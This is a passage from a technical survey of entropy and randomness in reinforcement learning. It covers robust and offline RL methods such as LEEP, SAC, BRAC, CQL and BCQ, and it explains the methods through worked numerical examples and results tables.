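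In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy agent acted almost deterministically while passing costly areas and more randomly afterwards. When a new obstacle appeared later on the route, it often found a way round. A standard policy with added noise could also get round the obstacle, but it strayed into the costly areas.

AIhub's *Maximum entropy RL provably solves some robust RL problems* (2021) presents the method as attractive because it is simpler than specialised robust algorithms, which need extra optimisation steps and more settings to tune. The theorem's set of altered dynamics resembles the set of environments that fit an offline dataset, with two differences. The theorem considers the worst case in its set, whereas the epistemic POMDP averages over the environments that fit the data. The size of the theorem's set also depends on the policy's entropy rather than on how much the data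 leave unknown.

### Spreading visits across states

A policy can choose its actions randomly and still stay close to a single route. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a bonus for the entropy of the states the agent visits:

E[Σ γᵗ r(s, a)] + α H(d)

Here d is the distribution of visits over states. Policy entropy tends to add small deviations along one dominant path, which helps little if a large obstacle blocks that path. State entropy encourages the agent to spread its visits over several good paths.

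Ashlag and colleagues prove that this objective also equals the worst-case return when an adversary picks the reward from a set. With policy entropy, the adversary's choice depends on the action probabilities in each state. State entropy makes it also depend on how often the agent visits the state, so the adversary can target the parts of the environment the agent relies on most.

They also show how α shapes the set when the adversary has a fixed budget ε. As α approaches zero, the expected reward in any state can fall by at most ε. As α grows, the limit applies only to the average over all states, so the adversary can concentrate the damage in a few of them. The 2019 paper had reported the opposite, that a higher α shrinks the set. The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Every reward in the 2019 set is higher than the original, and a higher α requires a larger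 increase. Ashlag and colleagues subtract that increase before comparing the sets.

For altered dynamics, they obtain a lower bound like the one from 2021, and they prove that no regulariser that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics can give the exact penalty. If every action in every state earns the same reward, the return is the same whatever the dynamics, so the correct penalty for uncertain dynamics is zero. Since such a regulariser does not depend on the reward, it would have to be zero for every reward to be exact, which rules out entropy.

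The experiments trained agents to cross an empty grid and then changed the grid. The state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy to keep training stable. Each method used the largest bonus that reduced its original performance by less than 5%.

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| A large wall blocks part of the grid | State entropy clearly best |
| Small obstacles scattered evenly | Both kinds of entropy help, policy entropy slightly more |
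| The goal moves to a random place | Policy entropy helps, state entropy helps more |

The last change is closest to the unknown goal in the 2019 theorem, and in that case visiting more of the grid and varying the actions both helped.

State entropy is harder to estimate than policy entropy, because the agent has to run the policy many times to find out which states it visits. With only four runs per estimate, its advantage over policy entropy in the puck-pushing task became uncertain. With a single run, the agent can maximise the estimate by always taking the longest route to the goal instead of spreading its visits over several routes. An offline learner would have to estimate which states the policy visits from its data, for example with a model of the environment.

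### Exploration and smoother optimisation

Entropy can also help when the agent faces no hidden facts and no adversary, partly because it encourages exploration. An online agent that settles on one action too early stops collecting evidence about the others, and an entropy bonus makes it settle later. An offline learner doesn't get this benefit because it collects no new data during training.

The other reason is that entropy can make the best policy easier to find. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested this on a five-by-five grid with a reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They computed each policy update exactly, so neither a lack of exploration nor noisy estimates could cause a failure. About 25% of training runs still ended with the policy that goes to the smaller reward, but none did when the researchers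 added an entropy bonus and gradually reduced it during training.

They explain this by the shape of the objective. The objective is almost flat near the inferior policy, and none of the small changes they sampled improved the policy. A valley of worse policies separates the inferior policy from the better solution. With an entropy bonus, many small changes are improvements, and a path opens between the two solutions.

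On simulated robots, the effect depended on the task. In Hopper and Walker, training with more random actions led to final rewards two to eight times those of the least random setting. In HalfCheetah, rewards were similar at every level of randomness. Ahmed and colleagues measured these rewards with the randomness switched off, so the gains in Hopper and Walker cannot come from hedging with random actions at test time.

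Offline algorithms also adjust their policies in small steps, so a smoother objective could help them even though exploration cannot. Comparing a trained policy with a version that always takes its most likely action can help separate this benefit from hedging. Hedging works only if the agent keeps acting randomly when it is tested, while a policy that was merely easier to find should do at least as well without the randomness. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) point out that many papers on maximum-entropy learning, including the one that introduced the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm, report results for the deterministic version.

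## When added randomness does not fit the agent's uncertainty

An agent that does not know which environment it is in needs the right amount of randomness in the right states, and in some problems it needs none. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues construct three small problems that show how badly a policy can perform when its randomness does not match the agent's uncertainty.

### Uncertainty that calls for no randomness

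In the first problem there are two possible environments, A and B, and two actions. Staying earns 0 in both. Switching earns 1 in A but −19 in B, and B has a posterior probability of 0.1. A policy that always switches is therefore optimal with probability 0.9, but its expected reward per step is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1

A uniformly random policy switches half as often and has an expected return of −0.5. In general, if B has probability ε, however small, the uniform policy does better whenever the loss from switching in B exceeds 1/ε − 1.

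However, always staying earns 0, which is better than either policy. An agent that switches with probability q earns −q per step on average, which is highest at q = 0. The uniform policy beats the confident one only because it switches less often.

The second problem has two equally likely environments, A and B, and three actions. Staying again earns 0. Switch 1 earns 1 in A and −2 in B, while switch 2 earns −2 in A and 1 in B. Each switch has an expected reward of −0.5, so the best memoryless policy always stays. Staying is not optimal in either environment, so no mixture of the two environments' optimal policies ever stays.

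An entropy bonus only lowers the expected reward here. With a temperature of α = 1, the Boltzmann policy for these expected rewards stays 45% of the time and loses 0.27 per step on average. An agent that remembers its rewards does much better, because trying switch 1 once tells it which switch to use from then on. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is −0.5 + 9 = 8.5, compared with 0 for the best memoryless policy.

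In both problems, as with the slot machine that has an untried arm, one choice does not affect the rewards available for the next, so a memoryless agent gains nothing by randomising.

### A tree that needs one coin toss

The third problem does call for randomness, but only in one state. The agent starts at the top of a binary tree and goes left or right at each of n levels. There are two equally likely environments, one with the goal at the leftmost position at the bottom and the other with the goal at the rightmost. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while reaching any other position at the bottom earns 0 and sends the agent back to the top. The agent always sees its position in the tree.

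A deterministic memoryless policy that always goes left succeeds immediately in one environment but never in the other. A deterministic memoryless policy whose path ends between the two outer positions never succeeds in either environment.

The best memoryless policy tosses a fair coin at the top. In the left half of the tree it then always goes left, and in the right half it always goes right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. If a policy succeeds with probability p on each attempt in either environment, its expected return is

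γⁿp / (1 − γⁿ + γⁿp)

Randomness below the top only lowers p. Suppose the agent still tosses a coin at the top but takes the correct turn at each lower level only 90% of the time. Then p is 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.19 for a tree with 10 levels and 0.008 for one with 40. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Policy | 10 levels | 20 levels | 40 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
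| Uniform at every level | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Coin at the top, 90% correct below | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Coin at the top, no randomness below | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Left first, then right (needs memory) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Proposition B.4 shows more generally that, for any minimum entropy a policy keeps in every state, there is a tree deep enough that the policy's gain over uniform action is very small compared with the best memoryless policy's gain.

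The result depends on that minimum. A policy that took the correct turn 99.9% of the time would have a return of 0.49 with 40 levels, almost as good as the best. But an entropy bonus produces such a policy only if the temperature α is very low. An agent that chooses every action by coin toss and never stops collects a total bonus of about 69α when γ is 0.99. If α is above 0.0145, that bonus exceeds the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent scores higher on its own objective by never finishing.

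Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues conclude that the degree of randomness should reflect the agent's uncertainty about the environment. In their example, an agent should act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in mazes where it is less confident. A single entropy bonus does not adjust for this difference. In the second problem, however, the agent is as uncertain as it can be and should still act deterministically.

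### LEEP: randomness from disagreement

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues developed LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) to tie randomness to uncertainty. It trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training situations. The policies tend to disagree where the samples support different behaviour, so the combined policy acts randomly there.

The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose four policies must choose between left and right. If all four choose left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. If three choose left with probability 0.9 and the fourth chooses right with probability 0.9, both actions have a maximum of 0.9, so the combined policy chooses each with probability 0.5. Averaging the four policies would instead give left a probability of 0.7. Ghosh, Rahme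 and colleagues call their method optimistic because it never rules out an action that one member favours.

During training, each policy maximises its own reward minus α times its KL divergence from the combined policy, where α now sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages behaviour that the other policies cannot also adopt. Without it, a policy trained in environment A of the three-action problem would learn to choose switch 1, another trained in B would learn to choose switch 2, and their combination would lose 0.5 per step.

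Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues prove that the combined policy is the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments if the penalty, which is based on the square root of the KL divergence, is strong enough. The strength required for the proof grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). In practice, they used the KL divergence without the square root and chose the strength by trying four values between 0.01 and 10 on one game.

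They tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. The agent sees an image and chooses among 15 actions. It trained on 200 levels of each game and was then tested on the full range of levels. LEEP used four policies and a penalty strength of 1. They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard online algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, here with an entropy bonus. Both methods had the same total amount of experience, and the results are averages over five training runs.

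LEEP had a clearly higher test return than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO and varied less between runs. LEEP also had a smaller gap between training and test returns in all four games. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training until it was below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

In further tests on Maze and Heist, an ensemble without LEEP's penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the policies instead of taking the maximum also gave a lower return than LEEP. Distral, a similar method for learning several tasks at once, learned the training levels faster but did not match LEEP on new ones.

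These tests show that both the penalty and the optimistic combination contribute, but they do not isolate the effect of random action. Each LEEP policy also kept PPO's entropy bonus, so the tests compared an entropy bonus alone with an entropy bonus plus linked policies. The researchers did not compare LEEP with a policy that was equally random on average but whose randomness was not guided by disagreement. They had also used Maze to choose the penalty strength, both for LEEP and for the methods they compared it with.

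### The same policy with and without its randomness

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) provides more direct evidence on random action. Keshari trained PPO on eight Procgen games and tested each network on new levels, both by sampling actions from its probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. Keshari also tested uniformly random actions on the same levels. Each result for a trained network is an average over six training runs.

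| Game | Uniform random | Sampled | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |

The same training method produced randomness that helped in one game and hurt in another. In Miner, the sampled policy scored five times as much as random play, while the deterministic version of the same network scored less than random play. In FruitBot, the deterministic version outscored the sampled policy in all six runs. In the other three games, the difference between the two was within the noise.

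Keshari suggests that the deterministic policy may repeat a failing path that random play would eventually leave, as the DQN agent repeated wrong labels on clothing images. Keshari did not isolate this cause. Another possible cause is that several buttons have the same effect in these games, which splits the probability of one move across several actions. However, adding up those probabilities before choosing did not raise the deterministic policy above random play in Miner or Heist.

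Keshari could not distinguish PPO from random play on new Heist levels, and longer training improved PPO's score only on the training levels. LEEP's gain on Heist may therefore be over a baseline close to chance. However, the set-ups differed, and Keshari's main runs were much shorter, at 8 million steps compared with LEEP's 50 million.

### How an entropy bonus can lead to worse states

An entropy bonus can also do harm when nothing is hidden. For example, it led an agent to choose a room with ten mediocre actions over a room with one good action. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that the same mechanism causes failures in control tasks that require precision.

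Their simplest example has a continuous action between −1 and 1. A negative action leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, any action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 and any other action earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that maximises reward should go to the good state and act precisely.

With α = 1, a maximum-entropy agent prefers the bad state. For continuous actions, the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the width of the range. The agent can use the whole range in the bad state, which has a width of 2, but only a width of 0.2 in the good state:

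Good state: 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61

Bad state: −1 + log 2 = −0.31

Discounting by γ = 0.99 changes these to −0.603 and −0.304. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learned to go to the bad state, while PPO without an entropy bonus learned to go to the good one. More training would not help SAC, because its policy is already close to the best one for its objective. Lowering the temperature α below about 0.87 would help, because the objective then favours the good state.

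Zhang and colleagues prove that such a trap can be built into any MDP with continuous actions. They insert an extra state between a chosen state and each possible next state. In each extra state, some actions continue as before and others end the episode. By adjusting the reward for ending and the share of actions that lead there, they can make the maximum-entropy policy at the chosen state follow any distribution, without changing the policy that maximises reward. By doing this at every state, they can make the maximum-entropy agent follow the worst policy in the original problem. They design the trap for a specific temperature, so the proof does not show how often such traps occur in ordinary tasks.

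Their experiments compared PPO and SAC on six simulated control tasks. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did much better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and making the Hopper robot move. On the quadrotor, SAC learned well with simplified physics but always failed with a more realistic model in which it had to control all four rotors separately.

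To check that entropy was the cause, they trained a second Q network without the entropy term. When the vehicle was about to leave the path, this network gave high values only to a small range of actions that steered it back. The network with the entropy term favoured an action that took the vehicle further off course, because it gave high values to later states in which the policy was very random.

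They then modified SAC so that it used the plain Q values wherever the two networks disagreed strongly. They also tested the usual automatic adjustment, which changes one temperature for all states. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed α = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC, entropy ignored in some states | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |

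The state-by-state change roughly halved the quadrotor's penalty, while adjusting a single temperature increased it. The evidence from the vehicle is weaker because its scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations between 637 and 868. Zhang and colleagues do not propose the state-by-state change as a practical algorithm, since the two sets of values are hard to compare accurately when there are many states and actions.

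Entropy was still useful on the tasks where SAC did better. In the task with a wall, PPO kept moving towards the wall because each step earned an immediate reward, and its policy became less random before it found a way round. SAC kept trying actions near the ends of the wall. In Hopper, entropy led SAC to lean forward into a pose that looked risky at that point in training but later made higher rewards possible.

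Another study of flying robots, *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025), also found a benefit. An agent trained with automatically adjusted entropy reached its target even from a starting point outside its training area. A deterministic agent that explored with added noise failed from a distant start, which the paper attributes to poor exploration. An offline learner does not get this exploration benefit.

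### Very large action sets

An entropy bonus also does more harm when there are more poor actions. If one action earns 1 and all others earn 0, a Boltzmann policy with α = 0.1 chooses the best of two actions 99.995% of the time but the best of 100,000 only 18% of the time. This problem affects language models because they choose each token, or word fragment, from many thousands. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) tested an artificial problem with 100,000 actions and found that an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. Measuring entropy only over the more probable tokens restored the benefit. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2026) instead adjusted the size of the bonus to the difficulty of each task, which improved results in mathematical reasoning.

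### Temperatures that follow uncertainty

Several researchers have made the temperature depend on how reliable the agent's estimates are. *Count-Based Temperature Scheduling for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* sets a separate temperature for each state, on the grounds that confidence in a value estimate grows as the agent updates it with more evidence.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, base the temperature on disagreement between two Q estimates. If d(s) is the largest difference between the two estimates for any action in state s, they set

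α(s) = d(s)/κ

where κ is a constant, and they add a minimum temperature. They prove that the KL divergence between the two resulting Boltzmann policies is then at most 2κ.

Suppose one estimate values left at 5 and right at 3, and the other values left at 3 and right at 5. With a low fixed temperature, the first policy would almost always go left and the second almost always right. With κ = 0.5, the temperature rises to 4, so the first policy goes left 62% of the time and the second 38%. Their divergence is 0.12, well below the limit of 1. In a state where the estimates agree, the temperature falls to its minimum and the policy becomes nearly deterministic. Such a rule would suit the binary tree if the two estimates came from its two possible environments, because their values for left and right would differ at the top.

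Hussing and colleagues instead aimed to make separate training runs on the same task produce similar behaviour. Their algorithm, QED, uses the two Q networks that many algorithms already train within a single run. On 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 and the variance of returns by about half. Average performance did not suffer, although the agent needed somewhat more experience. The experiments do not test whether the added randomness helps in an environment that differs from the training environment.

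Other methods vary entropy over time. *Tracking Drift* (2026) raises the temperature when measurements suggest the environment is changing, so that the agent adapts faster, and lowers it when the environment is stable. In tests on 12 tasks with four kinds of change, the agent lost a smaller share of its performance with this method and recovered faster from abrupt changes.

*Mind Your Entropy* (2025) criticises the standard automatic adjustment for pushing entropy towards the same target in every situation, and proposes a limit on entropy over a whole trajectory instead. In the binary tree, the best memoryless policy has an entropy of 0.693 at the top and zero everywhere below, so a target for the whole path would fit it better than a target for each step. But a whole-path target sets only the total, so the agent could still be random in the wrong states.

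All methods that rely on disagreement need it to reflect what the agent does not know. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of simulated driving, points out that the members of an ensemble that predicts observations may agree even when another vehicle is hidden, provided the visible part of the scene is easy to predict. Even perfectly measured uncertainty would not be enough in the three-action problem, because the two environments disagree strongly about both switches. A temperature based on that disagreement would make the agent switch more often when it should stay.

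In offline learning, value estimates tend to differ most from one another for actions that the dataset rarely or never contains, and a higher temperature makes the policy more likely to choose those actions. Taricco (2026) identifies this as the main risk of entropy in offline learning in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Hussing and colleagues also warn that high temperatures amplify extrapolation error.

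Suppose the data cover left well and two Q networks both value it at 5, but one values right at 7 and the other at 1. An agent that uses their average and sets κ to 1 responds to this disagreement with a temperature of 6, and goes right 46% of the time. A pessimistic agent that uses the lower estimate and a low temperature treats the same disagreement as a reason to avoid right, and almost never goes that way.

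## Penalties that keep a policy close to the data

A temperature that rises with uncertainty can push an offline agent towards the actions it knows least about. Penalties for moving away from the behaviour policy μ also produce random policies, but they concentrate the randomness on actions that appear in the data. Because this randomness comes largely from μ, it suits the agent's uncertainty only if μ varied its actions in response to similar uncertainty.

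### The KL-regularised policy

For a single choice, an agent with a KL penalty maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α · KL(π‖μ)

As for the Boltzmann policy, setting the derivative for each action to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives

Q(a) − α log π(a) + α log μ(a) − α − λ = 0

and the solution is

π(a) ∝ μ(a) · exp(Q(a)/α)

*q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents this policy and the Boltzmann policy as solutions to the same problem with different regularisers. The two policies' formulas differ only by the factor μ(a).

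Suppose the delivery robot's dataset contains 1,000 passes through a junction: 600 to the left, 390 straight on and 10 to the right. The robot estimates the values of these actions at 4, 5 and 6. The first two estimates are correct, but the true value of going right is 0, because it leads to a door that is normally locked and happened to be open on those ten passes.

| Policy | Left | Straight | Right | True expected return |
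|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| KL penalty, α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 4.17 |
| KL penalty, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 4.44 |
| KL penalty, α = 10 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 4.37 |
| Copy of μ | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 4.35 |

With a small α the robot relies too much on its overestimate, and with a large α it does little more than copy μ. Always going straight would earn 5, so randomness has no value of its own here. The penalty helps because it keeps the robot from acting on a bad estimate.

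The robot can learn this policy without a model of μ by copying the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(Q/α). If α = 1 and we subtract 4 from every estimate to keep the numbers small, the weights are 1 for left, 2.72 for straight and 7.39 for right. The weighted totals are 600, 1,060 and 74, which give the probabilities in the table. Taricco describes two common algorithms that extract a policy this way, advantage-weighted actor-critic and implicit Q-learning. Their policy updates use only actions in the dataset.

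### An entropy bonus and a pull towards the data

Writing out the KL divergence splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(π‖μ) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) + Σ π(a) log μ(a) = H(π) + E[log μ(a)]

A KL penalty is therefore an entropy bonus plus a term that favours actions common in the data. At the junction, with α = 1, that term subtracts 0.51 from the value of going left, 0.94 from going straight and 4.61 from going right. The adjusted values are 3.49, 4.06 and 1.39, and the KL-regularised policy is the Boltzmann policy for these values. If an action never appears in the data, log μ is minus infinity and the agent never chooses it.

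A plain entropy bonus lacks this term, and its absence can do harm even when the agent ranks the unrecorded actions last. Suppose left and straight are the only recorded actions, and the robot could also make 100 other movements, each with an estimated value of 2. With α = 1, an entropy-regularised robot chooses an unrecorded movement 78% of the time. Robots with continuous controls face a similar problem, because a dataset may cover only a small part of the possible actions, and the value estimates for the rest are unreliable.

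The KL penalty keeps the robot's policy close to the data, but it does not account for how accurate the robot's estimates are. With 100,000 recorded passes in the same proportions, the robot could estimate what happens on the right far more accurately. The factor μ(a) would be the same, however, so at a fixed α the penalty would be just as strong.

### Where the main algorithms use randomness

Ghosh and colleagues cite batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), developed by Fujimoto and colleagues, as an example of a stochastic design choice. BCQ draws several candidate actions from a model of μ, adjusts each slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. With one candidate and no adjustment, BCQ amounts to behaviour cloning. As the number of candidates and the permitted adjustment grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, which always picks the action with the highest estimated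 value of all actions.

Without any adjustment, a robot with ten candidates would go straight at the junction 90% of the time and right 10%. With 100 candidates, it would go right 63% of the time. The remaining randomness comes from whether a rare action happens to be among the candidates, and is unrelated to how uncertain the robot is about that action.

Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, restricts the candidate actions to prevent extrapolation error. In one test, it learned from the data of an expert whose actions were replaced by random ones 30% of the time, with noise added to the rest. BCQ strongly outperformed this noisy expert by filtering out the errors, which made up most of the variation in the data.

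Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a general framework called BRAC to find out which parts of such methods matter. BRAC can apply a penalty only when it updates the policy, or it can also subtract the penalty from the target for Q, so that Q includes penalties for future departures from the data. For the KL version, they first train a copy of μ, then estimate the penalty as the average of log π(a|s) − log μ(a|s) over actions drawn from π. Without the log μ term, the algorithm becomes SAC.

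The experiments compared the variants on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million transitions for each robot. Penalising the Q target worked slightly better in most cases. The KL divergence had no consistent advantage over other measures of distance, including the Wasserstein distance, which contains no entropy term. SAC learned a useful policy for only one of the four robots, while the KL version worked for all four. This suggests that keeping the policy close to the data matters much more than the entropy bonus, although the comparison is not perfectly controlled because SAC adjusted its temperature automatically.

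Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the value estimates instead of restricting the policy. It trains Q on the usual Bellman target and adds a penalty proportional to

log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) − E[Q(s, a)], with a drawn from the data

CQL's penalty lowers the values of actions with high estimates and raises those of recorded actions. It equals the average of −log π(a|s) over recorded actions, where π is the Boltzmann policy for Q at temperature 1. This is the usual training loss for behaviour cloning, so CQL pulls the Boltzmann policy towards μ and makes it about as random as the data.

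Kumar and colleagues prove that a closely related version of CQL maximises the return estimated from the dataset minus a multiple of Σ π(a)(π(a)/μ(a) − 1). This sum also measures distance from μ, but it penalises rare actions more heavily than the KL divergence does. For a policy that always goes right at the junction, it is 99, while the KL divergence is 4.61. In their theory, the penalty needed to guarantee a cautious estimate shrinks as the dataset grows, so CQL's penalty can be adjusted to the size of the dataset, unlike a fixed KL penalty.

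CQL uses entropy in two places. The logarithm in the penalty comes from an entropy term that Kumar and colleagues use to choose which actions to penalise. The policy update also has an entropy bonus, which comes from SAC, the algorithm they extended with about 20 lines of code. Their version for Atari games has no separate policy network and omits this bonus. Trained on 1% of the recorded play, it scored 61.1 on Breakout, where the better of two rival methods scored 11.0.

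Their results on D4RL also show when a plain entropy bonus fails. The table gives scores averaged over three simulated robots, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The version of BRAC in the table applies its penalty to the Q target.

| Source of the data | Cloning | SAC | BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.5 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 17.7 |
| Partly trained policy | 23.9 | −0.9 | 53.0 | 60.5 |
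| Expert | 113.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 122.9 |
| Random policy and expert | 4.0 | 19.8 | 5.3 | 98.0 |

SAC did about as well as the methods designed for offline learning when the data came from a random policy, which had tried a wide range of actions. It did no better than acting at random when the data came from a single trained policy. BRAC also failed on expert data, so penalising a policy for moving away from the data does not guarantee success.

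*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) presents a successor to CQL that still relies on closeness to the data. Each target uses rewards from several consecutive recorded steps, which moves the estimates towards the values of μ. This regularises the policy indirectly and makes the estimates less pessimistic. On D4RL, the method consistently outperformed single-step methods.

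The authors of BCQ, BRAC and CQL all set out to deal with overestimated values, not hidden states.

### Diffusion, flow and heavy-tailed policies

Many robot policies draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak and so fits poorly when the data contain several good ways of acting. Suppose half the recorded drivers steer round an obstacle at −1 and half at +1. A Gaussian policy trained to copy them has a mean of 0, so its most likely action is to drive straight into the obstacle.

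A diffusion policy avoids this by starting from random noise and turning it into an action over several denoising steps. The starting noise determines which way the driver goes. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adds an entropy bonus to such a policy. The entropy of a diffusion policy is normally hard to compute, so the paper approximates it from the last denoising step. The objective also rewards high Q estimates and includes a cloning term that keeps the policy near the data.

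They want the policy to consider actions outside the dataset so that it does not overfit to poor or unbalanced data. They acknowledge that this can make value estimates less accurate, since the agent cannot test those actions. To compensate, they train 64 Q networks and use the average estimate minus four standard deviations. An unfamiliar action therefore scores well only if nearly all the networks give it a high value.

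| D4RL tasks | Diffusion policy without these additions | With entropy and 64 Q networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 69.6 | 86.7 |
| Robot hand | 65.1 | 69.2 |
| Kitchen tasks | 69.0 | 75.7 |

Most of the gain in the mazes probably comes from the Q networks. On the four harder mazes, raising their number from 2 to 64 increased the average score from 63.3 to 85.2 with the entropy bonus in place. Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature α while keeping the other parts of the method. Averaged over the tasks in each group, their scores were:

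| Tasks | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 | Automatic α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 81.5 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| Three walking robots | 79.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Two robot-hand tasks | 59.4 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 63.2 | 79.2 |
| Two kitchen tasks | 68.8 | 71.3 | 64.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |

A small entropy bonus helped in every group, and automatic adjustment helped a great deal with the robot hand. A fixed bonus of 0.1 hurt in the kitchen, where the score on one task fell from 80.6 to 54.4. The gains are the clearest signs that entropy can be useful offline once something else controls extrapolation error. They don't show that acting randomly caused the improvement, since the bonus also changes how the policy and the Q networks learn.

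Flow policies, which Taricco reviews, also turn noise into actions, but the effect of their transformation on probability is easier to calculate. The entropy of the resulting policy is the entropy of the starting noise plus the average logarithm of how much the transformation stretches it. Doubling the width of a one-dimensional distribution adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its entropy, and halving the width subtracts the same amount. Some flow policies move the noise continuously along a learned velocity field and add up the stretching along the way. This takes a lot of computation when there are many action dimensions, and it introduces numerical error. Entropy is easier to control when it can be calculated, but the designer still has to decide how much the agent needs.

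Heavy-tailed policies keep a single peak but make actions far from it more likely. A Gaussian draws an action more than three scale units from its centre 0.3% of the time, compared with about 20% for the heaviest-tailed Student's t distribution that Zhu and colleagues use. Their policy learns how heavy its tails should be separately for each action dimension. They argue that such distributions are less sensitive to outliers and can help a policy escape poor solutions during training.

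On nine D4RL datasets, replacing a standard Gaussian policy with a heavier-tailed Student's t improved results by up to about 20%, depending on the algorithm. Distributions with very light tails did badly offline because they gave some recorded actions zero probability, which makes the usual training loss undefined. In a test with a walking robot, the standard Gaussian settled on its final actions more slowly than the heavy-tailed policies. Heavy tails may therefore help by speeding up learning rather than by making behaviour more random afterwards.

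### When the recorded decision-maker knew more

Recorded actions can look random because the person who chose them saw something that is missing from the data. Suppose 70% of patients have disease A and 30% have disease B, and the two groups look identical in the records. The doctor used an unrecorded test result to prescribe the right drug every time, so the dataset shows 70% of the patients on drug A and 30% on drug B, all cured.

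In general, if h is the hidden fact and o is what the learner observes, the recorded policy is

μ(a|o) = Σ P(h|o) · μ(a|o, h)

When the expert always takes the one right action for each h, μ(a|o) is the probability, given o, that a is right. A policy that copies μ therefore chooses each action with the probability that it is right.

The copy cures 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of patients at the first attempt, while always prescribing drug A would cure 70%. More data would not help, because both drugs cured everyone who received them in the records, so the learner estimates a value of 1 for both. When the values are equal, the KL-regularised policy equals μ for every α. The error comes from confounding, since the missing test result influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome.

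If patients can return until they are cured, the copy's randomness becomes useful. Always prescribing drug A never cures the 30% who need the other drug, whereas the copy eventually cures everyone and averages one wrong prescription per patient. A fair coin has the same average, as in the guessing game. The best memoryless policy again chooses in proportion to square roots, prescribing drug A 60% of the time and averaging 0.92 wrong prescriptions per patient.

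A combination of regularisers produces exactly this policy. When the estimated values are equal, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus of the same size add up to

−KL(π‖μ) + H(π) = E[log μ(a)] + 2H(π)

which is the objective of the best guesser with μ in place of the posterior. Its solution is proportional to √μ. This is a case in which behaviour and entropy regularisation together supply the right amount of randomness without anyone calculating the agent's uncertainty, because the expert's choices already reveal how common each hidden case is.

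The result assumes that the expert is always right, that each patient keeps the same disease, and that visits are unlimited. It also depends on why the expert's choices varied. If both drugs work for everyone and the doctor just prefers drug A, the dataset looks the same, but every policy cures every patient at once. If the variation is error, as in the noisy data given to BCQ, the learner should remove it. The frequencies of the recorded actions cannot distinguish these cases. Poor outcomes after some actions may reveal errors, but if outcomes are good after every action, the doctor could have used a hidden test or had a harmless preference.

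Remembering which drug has failed would reduce the average to 0.3 wrong prescriptions, but the learner cannot pick up this behaviour by copying. The recorded doctor never had to respond to a failure, so the data contain no second prescriptions.

### Deterministic methods and deterministic tests

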